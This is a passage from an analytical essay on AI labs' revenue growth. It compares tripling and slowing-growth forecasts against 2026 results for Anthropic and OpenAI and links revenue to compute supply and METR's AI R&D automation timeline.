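*R* is research output, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the fraction of AI research and development that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so *L* is divided by 1 − *f*. *S* is how efficiently software uses computing power, and *S*′ is how fast it improves. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output responds to extra labour and computing power, and β sets how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. The fraction *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as *C* × *S* grows.

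Computing power therefore makes AI systems more capable directly, through *C* × *S*, and also lets researchers run more experiments, which improves *S*. ζ is about 0.7 at the middle of METR's ranges. A lab with 7.5 times less computing power, the gap between the two budgets in August 2030, would then produce about a quarter as much research with the same staff and level of automation.

METR assumes that computing power grows 2.6x a year until 2029. Growth then slows, from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x by 2058. In the median result, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. When METR varied the model's parameters, this date depended most on β and on how quickly better AI turns into more automation. But METR used the same path for computing power throughout, so it published no date for slower compute growth.

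The equations can also be solved for other paths. The table below uses the middle of METR's range for every parameter and assumes labs spend a constant share of revenue on computing. It keeps the round figure of 30% more computing per dollar each year. All three paths follow METR's growth rate until August 2026.

| Path for computing power | Growth, August 2026 to August 2030 | AI can do 99% of AI R&D |
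|---|---|---|
| Revenue triples every year | 231-fold | Late 2030 |
| METR's own assumption | about 30-fold | Early 2033 |
| Revenue growth with a 2-year half-life | 31-fold | Late 2033 |

Switching from the slower revenue curve to constant tripling brings the date forward by about three years. This gap is more informative than either date, because each date comes from a single run rather than from METR's full range of parameters.

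On these assumptions, revenue on the slower curve pays for about as much computing in 2030 as METR assumes, and the two paths separate only after that. Doubting that revenue will keep tripling is therefore little reason to change METR's forecast date for automation. If revenue does triple every year, automation should arrive considerably sooner, as long as suppliers can produce enough chips.

The assumption that computing gets cheaper is important here. If prices stayed the same, revenue on the slower curve would pay for only an 11-fold increase in computing power by August 2030. By August 2032, computing power would be growing just 15% a year, and 99% automation would come years later than METR forecasts.

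A lab's compute budget has to cover both research and serving customers, and serving customers cost OpenAI 61% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If revenue grew mainly because customers used more computing, research would gain less than the table suggests. Labs could have more left for research if they charged higher prices or served customers more efficiently.

METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless someone deliberately slows progress or it "hits a wall". In its example of a wall, growth in computing and human labour slows around 2030, and there is a lack of new ideas and of useful new ways to spend money. A slowdown in revenue could slow the growth in computing and labour even if new ideas and useful ways to spend money were still available.

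Both models also leave out AI's effect on the wider economy, and with it the loop described earlier between better AI, revenue and computing power. So they probably understate how far apart the fast and slow cases could end up.

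## How past forecasts fared, and whether growth is now slowing

Several forecasts of the labs' revenue made in 2025 and early 2026 are now old enough to check. Most were too low, and forecasts of slowing growth generally missed by more than those that extended a trend. But each lab has had a couple of weak months since the summer of 2026, so today's forecasts could be too high.

### Earlier forecasts

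FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) built up a forecast of OpenAI's run rate product by product. Epoch AI extended each lab's own growth trend in February 2026. Amodei gave his guess in an interview for a December 2025 magazine profile, which Fortune (2026) quoted. The other predictions in the table come from the labs and from forecasts described earlier.

| Date | Forecaster and method | Prediction | Outcome so far |
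|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's own projection | Revenue of $12.7B in 2025 | About $13B |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, growth close to tripling | Leading lab has revenue of $45B in 2026 and a $100B run rate by mid-2027 | Anthropic on course for about $53B in 2026, with a run rate of $81B at the end of October |
| May 2025 | FutureSearch, product by product | OpenAI's run rate reaches $39B by mid-2027 (80% interval $11B to $70B) | Passed $40B by August 2026 |
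| 2025 | OpenAI's own projection | Revenue of $129B in 2029 | Too early to score |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic's own projection | Revenue of $70B in 2028 | Run rate of $71B at the end of September 2026 |
| December 2025 | Amodei's judgement | Anthropic's revenue probably passes OpenAI's within a year | Passed it in the second quarter of 2026 |
| February 2026 | Epoch AI, trends extended | Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026 | Overtook it in the second quarter |
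| Early 2026 | AI Futures Project, trends extended | Run rates of $100B (Anthropic) and $60B (OpenAI) at the end of 2026 | $81B (end of October) and $50B (end of November) |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's own projection | Revenue of $36B in 2026 | $22.4B in nine months |

FutureSearch's forecast started from an OpenAI run rate of about $8 billion in March 2025. The run rate would have to roughly double each year to reach $39 billion by mid-2027, and grow 2.6-fold a year to reach even the top of the forecast's interval. Tripling each year would bring it to $95 billion by then. FutureSearch therefore gave constant tripling less than a one-in-ten chance, although it estimated that OpenAI was growing at about that pace at the time. At the end of September 2026, the actual run rate was about $50 billion, compared with $42 billion if it had tripled each year and $23 billion if it had doubled.

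A large part of the error probably came from underestimating revenue from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In FutureSearch's median case, agents would bring OpenAI only $3.7 billion a year by mid-2027, mostly from research assistants, and no AI software engineers would be on sale. Coding agents then set off the revenue surge that began in late 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also attributes part of OpenAI's recovery this autumn to a greater focus on agents.

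How far the forecast missed depends on when we check. FutureSearch marked it as superseded in June 2026, when OpenAI's run rate was roughly $25 billion and the median path was at about $19 billion. By the end of September, OpenAI's run rate was more than twice the median path. The interval may still hold, because OpenAI would have to grow at an annual pace of about 1.8x from November to pass the upper end of $70 billion by mid-2027.

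The revenue path in *AI 2027* has been more accurate than most of the cautious forecasts. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If its run rate stayed at the October level, its revenue for the year would be about $53 billion, compared with $45 billion for the scenario's fictional lab. Its run rate needs to grow only 23% in eight months to reach $100 billion by mid-2027. But the comparison favors the scenario because "the leading lab" can be whichever company turns out to have grown fastest. OpenAI, which led when Dean wrote the forecast, is on track for about $35 billion in 2026.

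Epoch AI's February projection was close, even though Epoch AI warned that extrapolating recent trends is "an aggressive way to forecast revenues" and suspected that Anthropic had already begun to slow. A reader replied that Anthropic would probably grow three- to fivefold in 2026 and would be lucky to match OpenAI by the end of the year. Anthropic grew much faster, from $9 billion at the start of the year to $81 billion by the end of October. The sevenfold pace that Epoch AI had measured since July 2025 would have given $46 billion by then, and the earlier tenfold pace would have given $61 billion.

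Accounting explains only part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic booked $11.6 billion in the second quarter and OpenAI booked $6.7 billion. When OpenAI put its September run rate on a gross basis for investors, the figure rose by about 40%. The same adjustment would raise OpenAI's second-quarter revenue to roughly $9.4 billion, still below Anthropic's.

The AI Futures Project's trend lines may turn out slightly too high. Anthropic would have to grow 23% in November and December combined, an annual pace of about 3.5x, to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI would have to grow 20% in December to reach $60 billion.

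### What the labs projected for themselves

OpenAI's projections have been accurate over short periods. It expected revenue of $12.7 billion for 2025, which was within a few percent of the result. For 2026, it booked about $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters, so it needs $13.6 billion in the fourth to reach the $36 billion projected in its July presentation. A run rate of $50 billion throughout the quarter would bring in $12.5 billion, leaving the year's total about 3% short.

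The shortfall in OpenAI's run rate was larger. At the end of November, the run rate was about 20% below the company's internal expectation, which must therefore have been around $62 billion. This barely affects 2026 revenue because most of the year had already passed, but OpenAI will start 2027 from a lower level than it planned.

OpenAI's long-range projections have risen several times, but not necessarily because it expects faster growth. Going from $13 billion in 2025 to $129 billion in 2029 means growing about tenfold in four years, or 77% a year on average, and so does going from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, as in the July presentation. OpenAI has moved the same average growth rate forward by a year and applied it to a higher starting figure, like the forecaster described earlier who restarts a slowing curve every year.

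Anthropic's long-range projection became outdated even faster. In late 2025 the company was reportedly projecting $70 billion of revenue for 2028. Reaching that from the $4.6 billion it booked in 2025 required average growth of about 2.5x a year, a little slower than tripling. Its run rate passed $70 billion less than a year later. If the run rate stays at its October level, Anthropic will book $81 billion in 2027, more than it had projected for 2028.

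Anthropic's short-range forecasts have been much closer. The company told investors to expect $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026 (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*), and it booked $11.6 billion, about 6% more. Much of the quarter had already passed when the press reported that projection. So internal sales data helps a great deal in forecasting the current quarter, but it did little to help either lab foresee the next few years.

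### Tripling and slowing growth against the combined total

A fairer comparison of the two methods uses the labs' combined run rate and the same starting date. The table uses the combined figures from You and Bye and assumes growth starts at tripling in both cases. In the slowing case, the log growth rate halves every two years.

| Starting date | Combined run rate | Constant tripling, August 2026 | Slowing growth, August 2026 | Actual, August 2026 |
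|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1B | $37B | $14B | $105B |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5B | $39B | $25B | $105B |
| Start of 2026 | $30B | $59B | $55B | $105B |

Both methods have underestimated revenue from every starting date, and the slowing-growth forecast has been the lower of the two each time. Projecting tripling from the start of 2024 would have given $6.3 billion a year later, close to the actual $6.5 billion. By the start of 2026, the forecast would have been $19 billion, while actual revenue was $30 billion. By that August, actual revenue was 2.8 times the forecast.

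Most of that gap comes from Anthropic. Annual tripling has fitted OpenAI well. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times its level a year earlier. But a forecaster who assumed the whole industry would triple because OpenAI did would have missed the arrival of Anthropic, which grew much faster and became larger than OpenAI.

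This record is weaker evidence for high forecasts than the number of misses suggests. Nearly all the 2025 forecasts missed the same event, the rapid growth in sales of coding tools, mostly Anthropic's, so their misses are closer to one failure than to several. Extrapolating the latest growth rate worked well for Anthropic in 2026, but doing the same for OpenAI at the end of 2023 would have produced a forecast that was far too high.

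### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's original prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, gave results only up to June. An amendment a week later added the third quarter. Rijo gives exact revenue of $16,956 million for the third quarter, $11,555 million for the second and $16,286 million for the first half, which leaves $4,731 million for the first quarter. These compare with OpenAI's reported figures as follows.

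| 2026 | Anthropic | Growth on previous quarter | OpenAI | Growth on previous quarter | Combined | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7B | – | $5.7B | – | $10.4B | – |
| Second quarter | $11.6B | 144% | $6.7B | 18% | $18.3B | 75% |
| Third quarter | $17.0B | 47% | $10.0B | 49% | $27.0B | 48% |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell by two thirds, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company also added less revenue in dollars, $5.4 billion after $6.8 billion the quarter before. Growth was certain to slow soon, because four quarters at 144% would make a company 36 times as large. Growth of 47% a quarter still multiplies revenue by 4.6 in a year.

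Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that Anthropic presented its revenue growth as rapid but slowing to investors at a private meeting in San Francisco, before the figures became public, and that some of those present expected the company to have to restrain its valuation target.

### How the choice of window changes the growth rate

The same company's annualised growth can come out at 1.7x or 14x, depending on which two dates we compare. To annualise growth over *m* months, we divide the later figure by the earlier one and raise the result to the power 12/*m*. The table shows the results for Anthropic.

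| Period | Change | Annualised growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 to end of October, run rate | $9B to $81B | 14 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026, revenue | $1.4B to $17.0B | 12.3 |
| Second to third quarter of 2026, revenue | $11.6B to $17.0B | 4.6 |
| End of July to end of October, run rate | $65B to $81B | 2.4 |
| End of July to end of September, run rate | $65B to $71B | 1.7 |
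| End of September to end of October, run rate | $71B to $81B | 4.9 |

The year-on-year figure is the steadiest and the slowest to reflect changes in growth. It was 14.7 in the second quarter, using the $787 million that Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives for a year earlier, so it fell only modestly in the third. Most of the growth it measures happened before the summer. The prospectus's net revenue retention of about 900% has the same limitation. It means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, but it doesn't show whether they were still increasing their spending in September.

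Quarterly comparisons also lag behind current growth. Revenue for a quarter is an average over three months, so the change from the second quarter to the third mostly reflects growth between mid-May and mid-August. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 4.5% a month in August and September, less than half the 9.6% a month needed for annual tripling, but it rose by 14% in October.

Those two slow months are probably real, even though the July figure comes from press reports. The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion at the end of July. Run rates are based mainly on the previous 28 days, so this is roughly July's annualized revenue. If August was midway between July and September, the three months average $68 billion, which matches the quarter's booked revenue almost exactly.

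October's figure is less reliable because it covers a single month. It also depends on a September run rate of about $71 billion, which Ehsan calculated because Anthropic had not published it as a headline number. If the true September figure was $70 billion, October's growth annualises to 5.8x, and if it was $72 billion, to 4.1x. An error of less than 2% in the September run rate thus changes the annual growth factor by almost one in either direction. A large project or a holiday within the 28 days could also distort the result.

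The three months from the end of July to the end of October are the best compromise in the table because they are recent and include both the weak months and the rebound. Revenue grew at a rate of 2.4x a year over that period, which is slower than tripling and far below the tenfold pace Anthropic had kept up for three years.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Price cuts are the easiest explanation to measure. According to the filing quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that money back raises quarterly growth from 47% to 52%, so lower prices directly explain about five percentage points of a 97-point fall.

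The true effect could be larger or smaller. Anthropic would have sold less at the old prices, because cheaper models encourage customers to use more, and it would have lost more customers to rivals who were cutting their own prices. Lower prices don't have to slow revenue growth if usage rises enough. OpenAI's revenue growth sped up in the same period, even though it made what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts.

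Stronger competition is a more convincing explanation for the weak summer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the practical quality of Anthropic's models suffered for a while. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points to users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, problems over data retention with Claude Fable, and the impressive performance of OpenAI's Astra. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic's run rate did rise by $10 billion in October, but one month is too short to confirm his explanation.

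He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, presumably because many people are on holiday. Last year's figures give little support to this. Anthropic's revenue grew 76% between the second and third quarters of 2025, from $787 million to $1,382 million, almost matching the 78% a quarter needed to stay on its long-run trend of growing tenfold a year. OpenAI's growth also sped up in the summer of 2026, when any general holiday effect should have slowed it down. Growth this fast could still hide a seasonal effect of a few percent, which would matter more as growth slows.

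Ehsan reports that the prospectus warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. The warning is weak evidence of when this will happen, because companies selling shares warn investors about almost every risk, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and no company can keep growing 14x a year. It is also compatible with both methods of projecting revenue. If Anthropic's growth slowed sharply from 14x a year to 3x and stayed there, constant tripling would be an accurate forecast from then on.

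### A slower market or a change in market share

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew 48% in the third quarter, down from 75% in the second. If Anthropic's customers had simply been moving to OpenAI, combined growth would have stayed at 75%, and the two labs would have booked about $32 billion in the third quarter, $5 billion more than they did.

OpenAI's gain could probably explain only a small part of Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter. Anthropic would have booked $28.2 billion if it had kept growing at its second-quarter rate of 144%, so it fell $11.3 billion short. OpenAI booked $10 billion, $2.1 billion more than if it had grown by 18% again. That extra revenue equals less than a fifth of Anthropic's shortfall, or about a quarter if OpenAI's sales are put on a gross basis.

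That result depends on treating 144% as Anthropic's normal growth, which is a very demanding standard. At its long-run pace of tenfold a year, Anthropic would have booked $20.5 billion, so it fell only $3.6 billion short. OpenAI's extra $2.1 billion then equals nearly 60% of the shortfall, or about 80% on a gross basis. The figures don't show which growth rate is normal, so the shortfall could be mostly due to the market or mostly due to OpenAI winning business back.

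The monthly run rates fit a shift in share between OpenAI and Anthropic better. Between mid-August and the end of September, OpenAI grew at an annual pace of five- or sixfold while Anthropic grew slowly. Anthropic then added $10 billion to its run rate in October, while OpenAI's stayed near $50 billion through November. Their combined growth was much steadier, at an annual pace of 3.1x from mid-August to the end of September and 2.6x in October.

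Alternating gains like these suggest that much of the monthly variation comes from which company has the more attractive models and prices at the time. They don't prove that customers are switching, because one first-time buyer might choose OpenAI in September and another might choose Anthropic in October.

The two labs' combined total also leaves out customers who move to Google or to a cheap open-weight model they run themselves, so the labs losing share to everyone else would look the same as the whole market growing more slowly. A shortage of computing capacity could also produce the same figures as weak demand, since a lab can't earn money from usage it has no chips to serve.

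### What recent growth says about the two curves

The labs' combined growth has slowed since August, but so far only to about the pace that both methods start from. Between mid-August and the end of October, the combined run rate grew at an annual pace of 2.9x, down from You and Bye's 7.5x for earlier in the year. If the August total was 5% too low or too high, the pace since then could be anywhere from about 2.3x to 3.7x.

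The curves are still too close together for this to favour any of them. Constant tripling from August gives $132 billion for the end of October, and a one-year half-life gives $130 billion. The two-year half-life curve won't be 10% below tripling until about May 2027.

Recent data can rule out some faster projections with more confidence. If Anthropic's run rate had kept growing tenfold a year from $65 billion in July, it would have reached about $116 billion by the end of October, but it was $35 billion lower. The combined total would have reached $160 billion at its earlier 7.5x pace.

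The amount of revenue the labs add each quarter may also be an early sign of slower growth. Their combined revenue rose by $7.8 billion in the second quarter and by $8.7 billion in the third. For revenue to triple every year, each quarter's increase has to be about 32% larger than the last, but the third quarter's was only 11% larger. If the labs kept adding $8.7 billion a quarter, their revenue would grow 2.3-fold over the next year, and percentage growth would continue to fall after that. But two increases are too few to establish a trend, especially since the first included Anthropic's extraordinary growth in the spring.

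Fourth-quarter revenue growth could be a misleading guide to whether either company's run rate is still growing quickly. If Anthropic's run rate grew at exactly a tripling pace after October, its revenue for the quarter would be about $22.3 billion, up 31%, and headlines would probably report another slowdown from 47%. OpenAI's revenue would rise by 25% even if its run rate stayed flat at $50 billion from September to the end of December, because the third quarter includes July and August, when it was earning much less.

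The combined run rate at the end of December will be a better guide. Constant tripling from August would bring it to about $159 billion, and slowing growth with a two-year half-life would bring it to about $155 billion. If OpenAI remained at $50 billion, Anthropic would need to reach at least $105 billion to match the lower figure, by growing about 14% a month in November and December, as it did in October. A combined total of $140 billion would count against both curves, since both assume that revenue was still tripling in August. It would suggest that a starting growth factor of 3 was too high, whether or not growth then slowed further.

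## What would keep growth high or bring it down

Recent revenue figures so far fit both constant tripling and slowing growth, so forecasters have to judge what drives growth. Those who expect constant tripling think better AI will keep opening new markets. Those who expect growth to slow doubt that those markets are large enough, or that the labs can get enough chips to serve them.

### New customers and new uses

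A lab's revenue can grow through diffusion, as more people start using what its models can already do, or through progress, as better models do work that earlier ones couldn't. You and Bye think a forecast depends partly on which matters more, because diffusion slows a lot after a few years, while progress can keep adding revenue as long as the models improve.

If each advance starts its own wave of adoption, the waves can add up to steady growth. Suppose a lab sells a chatbot that can earn at most $10 billion a year and a coding agent that can earn at most $90 billion. Both follow logistic curves, with the agent two years behind, and for each product the ratio of revenue won to revenue still available rises ninefold each year.

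| Year | Chatbot | Coding agent | Total | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0B | $0.1B | $1.1B | – |
| 1 | $5.0B | $1.1B | $6.1B | 5.4 |
| 2 | $9.0B | $9.0B | $18.0B | 3.0 |
| 3 | $9.9B | $45.0B | $54.9B | 3.0 |
| 4 | $10.0B | $81.0B | $91.0B | 1.7 |
| 5 | $10.0B | $88.9B | $98.9B | 1.1 |

The total triples in years 2 and 3, even though the chatbot has almost stopped growing. Growth then falls sharply because no third product arrives. A third product with a ceiling of $810 billion, again arriving two years after the previous one, would keep the total growing by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4 each year through year 5.

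In this example, each ceiling has to be nine times the last, because two years of tripling multiply revenue by nine. If every new product had the same $10 billion ceiling, revenue would grow linearly, by about $5 billion a year on average. Continued tripling therefore requires a steady supply of new markets, each much larger than the last.

The labs have had two such waves so far, from ChatGPT and then from coding agents. The first raised OpenAI's revenue from $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion during 2023. Anthropic fully launched Claude Code in May 2025, and by September the product was earning over $500 million a year, with usage up more than tenfold in three months (Anthropic, 2025). PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) later put annual revenue from Claude Code at $2.5 billion. Claude Code is only part of this market, since programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools.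 The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to business demand for coding.

You and Bye date the second wave to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, about three years after ChatGPT. If waves keep arriving three years apart, each market has to be 27 times as large as the one before to keep revenue tripling every year. If coding agents levelled off at, say, $200 billion a year, the next wave would have to be worth about $5.4 trillion a year.

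Growth from the coding wave may already have peaked. The two labs' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. You and Bye think growth could slow quickly, as it did after ChatGPT, unless AI soon crosses another threshold, such as agents that can take on large projects or automate office work outside programming.

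There are signs of demand outside coding, though they come from people optimistic about the labs. DeLong, an economist, relays an analysis that describes Anthropic's business as anchored in coding but increasingly used for general "agentic" work, with customers still early in adopting it. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, sees a mismatch between what AI can do and the value companies get from it (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*). If she is right, AI use could still spread much further, even with today's models.

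Customer data fits this picture but doesn't show how much of the growth came from diffusion and how much from progress. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, while its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times as large. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, existing customers supplied about 70% of the growth. Some of them probably found new uses for better models. But ordinary diffusion also raises existing customers' spending, as when a company first buys Claude for 50 programmers and later for 500.

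Customers may also decide that they are spending too much. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies pushing back against their AI bills, and warned that this could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals because it depends on business customers. Growth has continued despite the backlash so far, with Anthropic's run rate rising from $47 billion in May to $81 billion at the end of October.

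### Revenue from each unit of computing

A lab needs chips to serve its customers, so its revenue depends on how much computing it has and how it uses it:

revenue = computing capacity × share used to serve customers × revenue per unit of that capacity.

The growth factors of the three terms multiply, so if capacity triples and revenue grows tenfold, the other two terms together have to grow 3.3-fold. Early in 2026, people who doubted, based on this arithmetic, that Anthropic could grow tenfold again underestimated how much more it could earn from the same chips. Anthropic had already moved much of its computing from research to customers, so it would have to earn more from each unit. Its run rate then more than tripled in a single quarter.

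In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh splits revenue per unit further, into the price of computing and the lab's margin on top of it. He estimates that Anthropic's margin on serving customers rose from 40% in 2025 to probably more than 80% for Claude Fable in 2026. A lab with margin *m* earns 1/(1 − *m*) dollars for each dollar it spends on serving customers, so a rise from 40% to 80% would triple revenue per dollar of cost, from $1.67 to $5.

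Each further tripling is harder to achieve. The next, to $15, would need a margin of 93%, and the one after that 98%. Dwarkesh finds margins in the mid-90s hard to believe, because a lab's margin depends on how much better its model is than the next best one. The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers is also limited. He estimates that this share was about a quarter at OpenAI in 2024 and is close to half now, so it could double at most once more, and only if OpenAI gave up research and training.

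Other estimates of Anthropic's margin support the same conclusion. DeLong cites an estimate that it rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year, enough to double revenue per dollar of cost. In *Revenue per megawatt*, the investor Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who puts the annual cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's annual revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue.

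Patel's figure is plausible. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) assumes that Anthropic averages 2 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and sells half of it to customers. Anthropic is on course for about $53 billion in revenue this year, or roughly $53 million for each megawatt it sells.

OpenAI's revenue has followed its computing capacity much more closely. Friar claims the two are directly related, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. OpenAI had about $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

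This doesn't prove that extra capacity creates revenue, because revenue also pays for capacity. OpenAI's revenue has kept up with its electricity use but not with its computing power, because a gigawatt of newer chips does far more computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Over those two years, its annual revenue per H100 equivalent fell from about $20,000 to $12,000.

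OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt of computing capacity diverged in 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each lab would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If both grew steadily towards 5.5 gigawatts, OpenAI's run rate was still about $10 billion per gigawatt in November, while Anthropic's rose from $6.4 billion per gigawatt at the start of the year to about $18 billion in October. The size of that increase is uncertain because the starting figure relies on an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Even so, the increase suggests that a lab's revenue can grow faster than its computing capacity for a while if customers want its models enough.

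Price competition works against this. The $600 million that Anthropic lost to lower prices in the third quarter equals 3.5% of its revenue, and Nolan reports that its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of expensive short-term computing. The price cuts were selective. Anthropic kept the base price of Fable at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when it released version 5.1 in September, while cutting costs for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

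Lower prices don't have to reduce revenue per chip, because each chip now serves more customers. DeLong relays an estimate that new AI chips produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as an H100, at about 70% higher cost. A lab could halve its prices and still earn more from each chip, as long as customers bought the extra tokens.

### How much computing the labs can get

If the labs triple their computing power, they can triple revenue without earning more from each unit of computing. The table shows how much revenue per unit has to grow each year at different rates of computing growth, if the share of computing that serves customers stays the same.

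| Annual growth in labs' computing power | To triple revenue | To grow revenue tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 0.75x | 2.5x |
| 3x | 1.0x | 3.3x |
| 1.7x | 1.8x | 5.9x |

OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, including gains from better chips, and the world's total AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. A lab's computing power can grow faster than the total only if its share increases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most computing power together used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller labs, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses.

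This leaves considerable room for growth, but only for a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two labs start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

Dwarkesh expects growth in that supply to slow before then. He breaks the current threefold annual growth into 1.4x from better chip technology, 1.2x from new factories and 1.8x from AI taking advanced production capacity away from phones and other devices. The last source is running out, because he expects AI's share of the most advanced production to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. The other two multiply to only about 1.7x a year. These are rough numbers from a post he gave himself two hours to write, but it is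 hard to see how AI could keep taking capacity from other devices once it has nearly all of it.

Together, these estimates imply a limit on the labs' computing in 2030. If the world's computing supply triples each year until the end of 2027 and then grows 1.7x a year, it will be about 18 times as large in August 2030 as in August 2026. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic have about 24% of the supply in August 2026. Even if they had all of it by August 2030, their computing would have grown only about 75-fold.

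Under the earlier assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, labs whose revenue tripled every year could pay for 231 times as much of it in August 2030. Suppliers could not provide anything close to that, so the labs would have to compete for what was available, and the price would rise. On the slower curve, with a two-year half-life, the labs could pay for a 31-fold increase, which looks achievable and would require about 42% of the world's supply.

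Limited supply therefore weakens the link between revenue and computing power more than it weakens the case for tripling revenue. If the labs earned three times as much from each unit of computing by 2030, revenue could triple every year with only 27 times as much computing. But when revenue rises because computing is more expensive, the extra money buys few extra chips. Even if revenue keeps tripling, the labs' computing may not grow in proportion to their budgets.

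Dwarkesh reports that chip rental prices on the open market have risen more than 40% since February 2026, and that Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the market price. That is more than $98,000 per chip a year. He thinks labs can pass such costs on to customers. If a weaker model needs two hours on a chip for a task that the best model finishes in one, the best model saves the customer $2 when chips rent for $2 an hour, and $20 when they rent for $20. More expensive computing therefore lets the lab with the most efficient model charge a larger premium.

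New chip factories won't quickly relieve a shortage. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, and a very large data centre one to three. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. If the trend at the time had continued, a lab would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing by around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

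That analysis predicted that growth in computing would soon slow, which has not happened yet. It put the growth of OpenAI's computing at 2.2x a year, while OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026. But fast growth up to 2026 is weak evidence about growth at the end of the decade, because a factory that takes four or five years to build must already be under construction to produce many chips in 2030.

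### How much the world could pay

The two labs' combined run rate in August 2030 would reach $8.5 trillion with constant tripling, or $1.1 trillion with slowing growth and a two-year half-life. The next table compares these with some familiar totals, all of them round figures except world GDP. The figure for labour income assumes that workers receive a little over half of world GDP.

| Today's total | Approximate size | $1.1T in 2030 would be | $8.5T in 2030 would be |
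|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the largest company | $0.75T | 1.5 times | 11 times |
| World spending on software | $1T to $1.5T | About the same | 6 to 9 times |
| World labour income | $65T | 2% | 13% |
| World GDP | $128T | 0.9% | 6.6% |

Even the slower forecast is ambitious. The two labs' combined revenue would pass that of today's largest company in mid-2029, only a year later than under constant tripling. They could reach that level as unusually successful software companies, since the world now spends about $1.1 trillion on software.

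If revenue kept tripling, the labs would have to take in several times today's total spending on software, so most of the money would have to come from what employers now spend on labour, or from new activity. Customers would also expect to save money by using AI. If they paid the labs half of what people would charge for the same work, $8.5 trillion of revenue would mean $17 trillion of work at human rates, about a quarter of the world's labour income.

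Dwarkesh gives a reason why customers would pay such sums. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, then at current American wages that chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times today's market price. One objection is that millions of extra engineers would drive down the value of each one. He replies that economists generally don't find that skilled immigration lowers wages in the long run, because more workers also bring more specialisation and innovation. He concedes that AI could add labour too quickly for this pattern to hold.

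One reader of his post objected that AI is worth this much only where nothing else holds up the work. Software nearly meets that condition, but a drug that AI designs in a day still needs human trials, which take as long as before. The reader also expected the $250,000 price to fall, perhaps to $50,000, once coding agents had taken over. At that price, the labs would have to sell five times as much AI labour to earn the same revenue.

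Coding alone is unlikely to support tripling through 2030. $8.5 trillion would pay 34 million engineers $250,000 each, and most of the world's programmers earn much less than that. For revenue to keep tripling, AI has to spread to other kinds of office work within about two years, on a larger scale than it has in programming.

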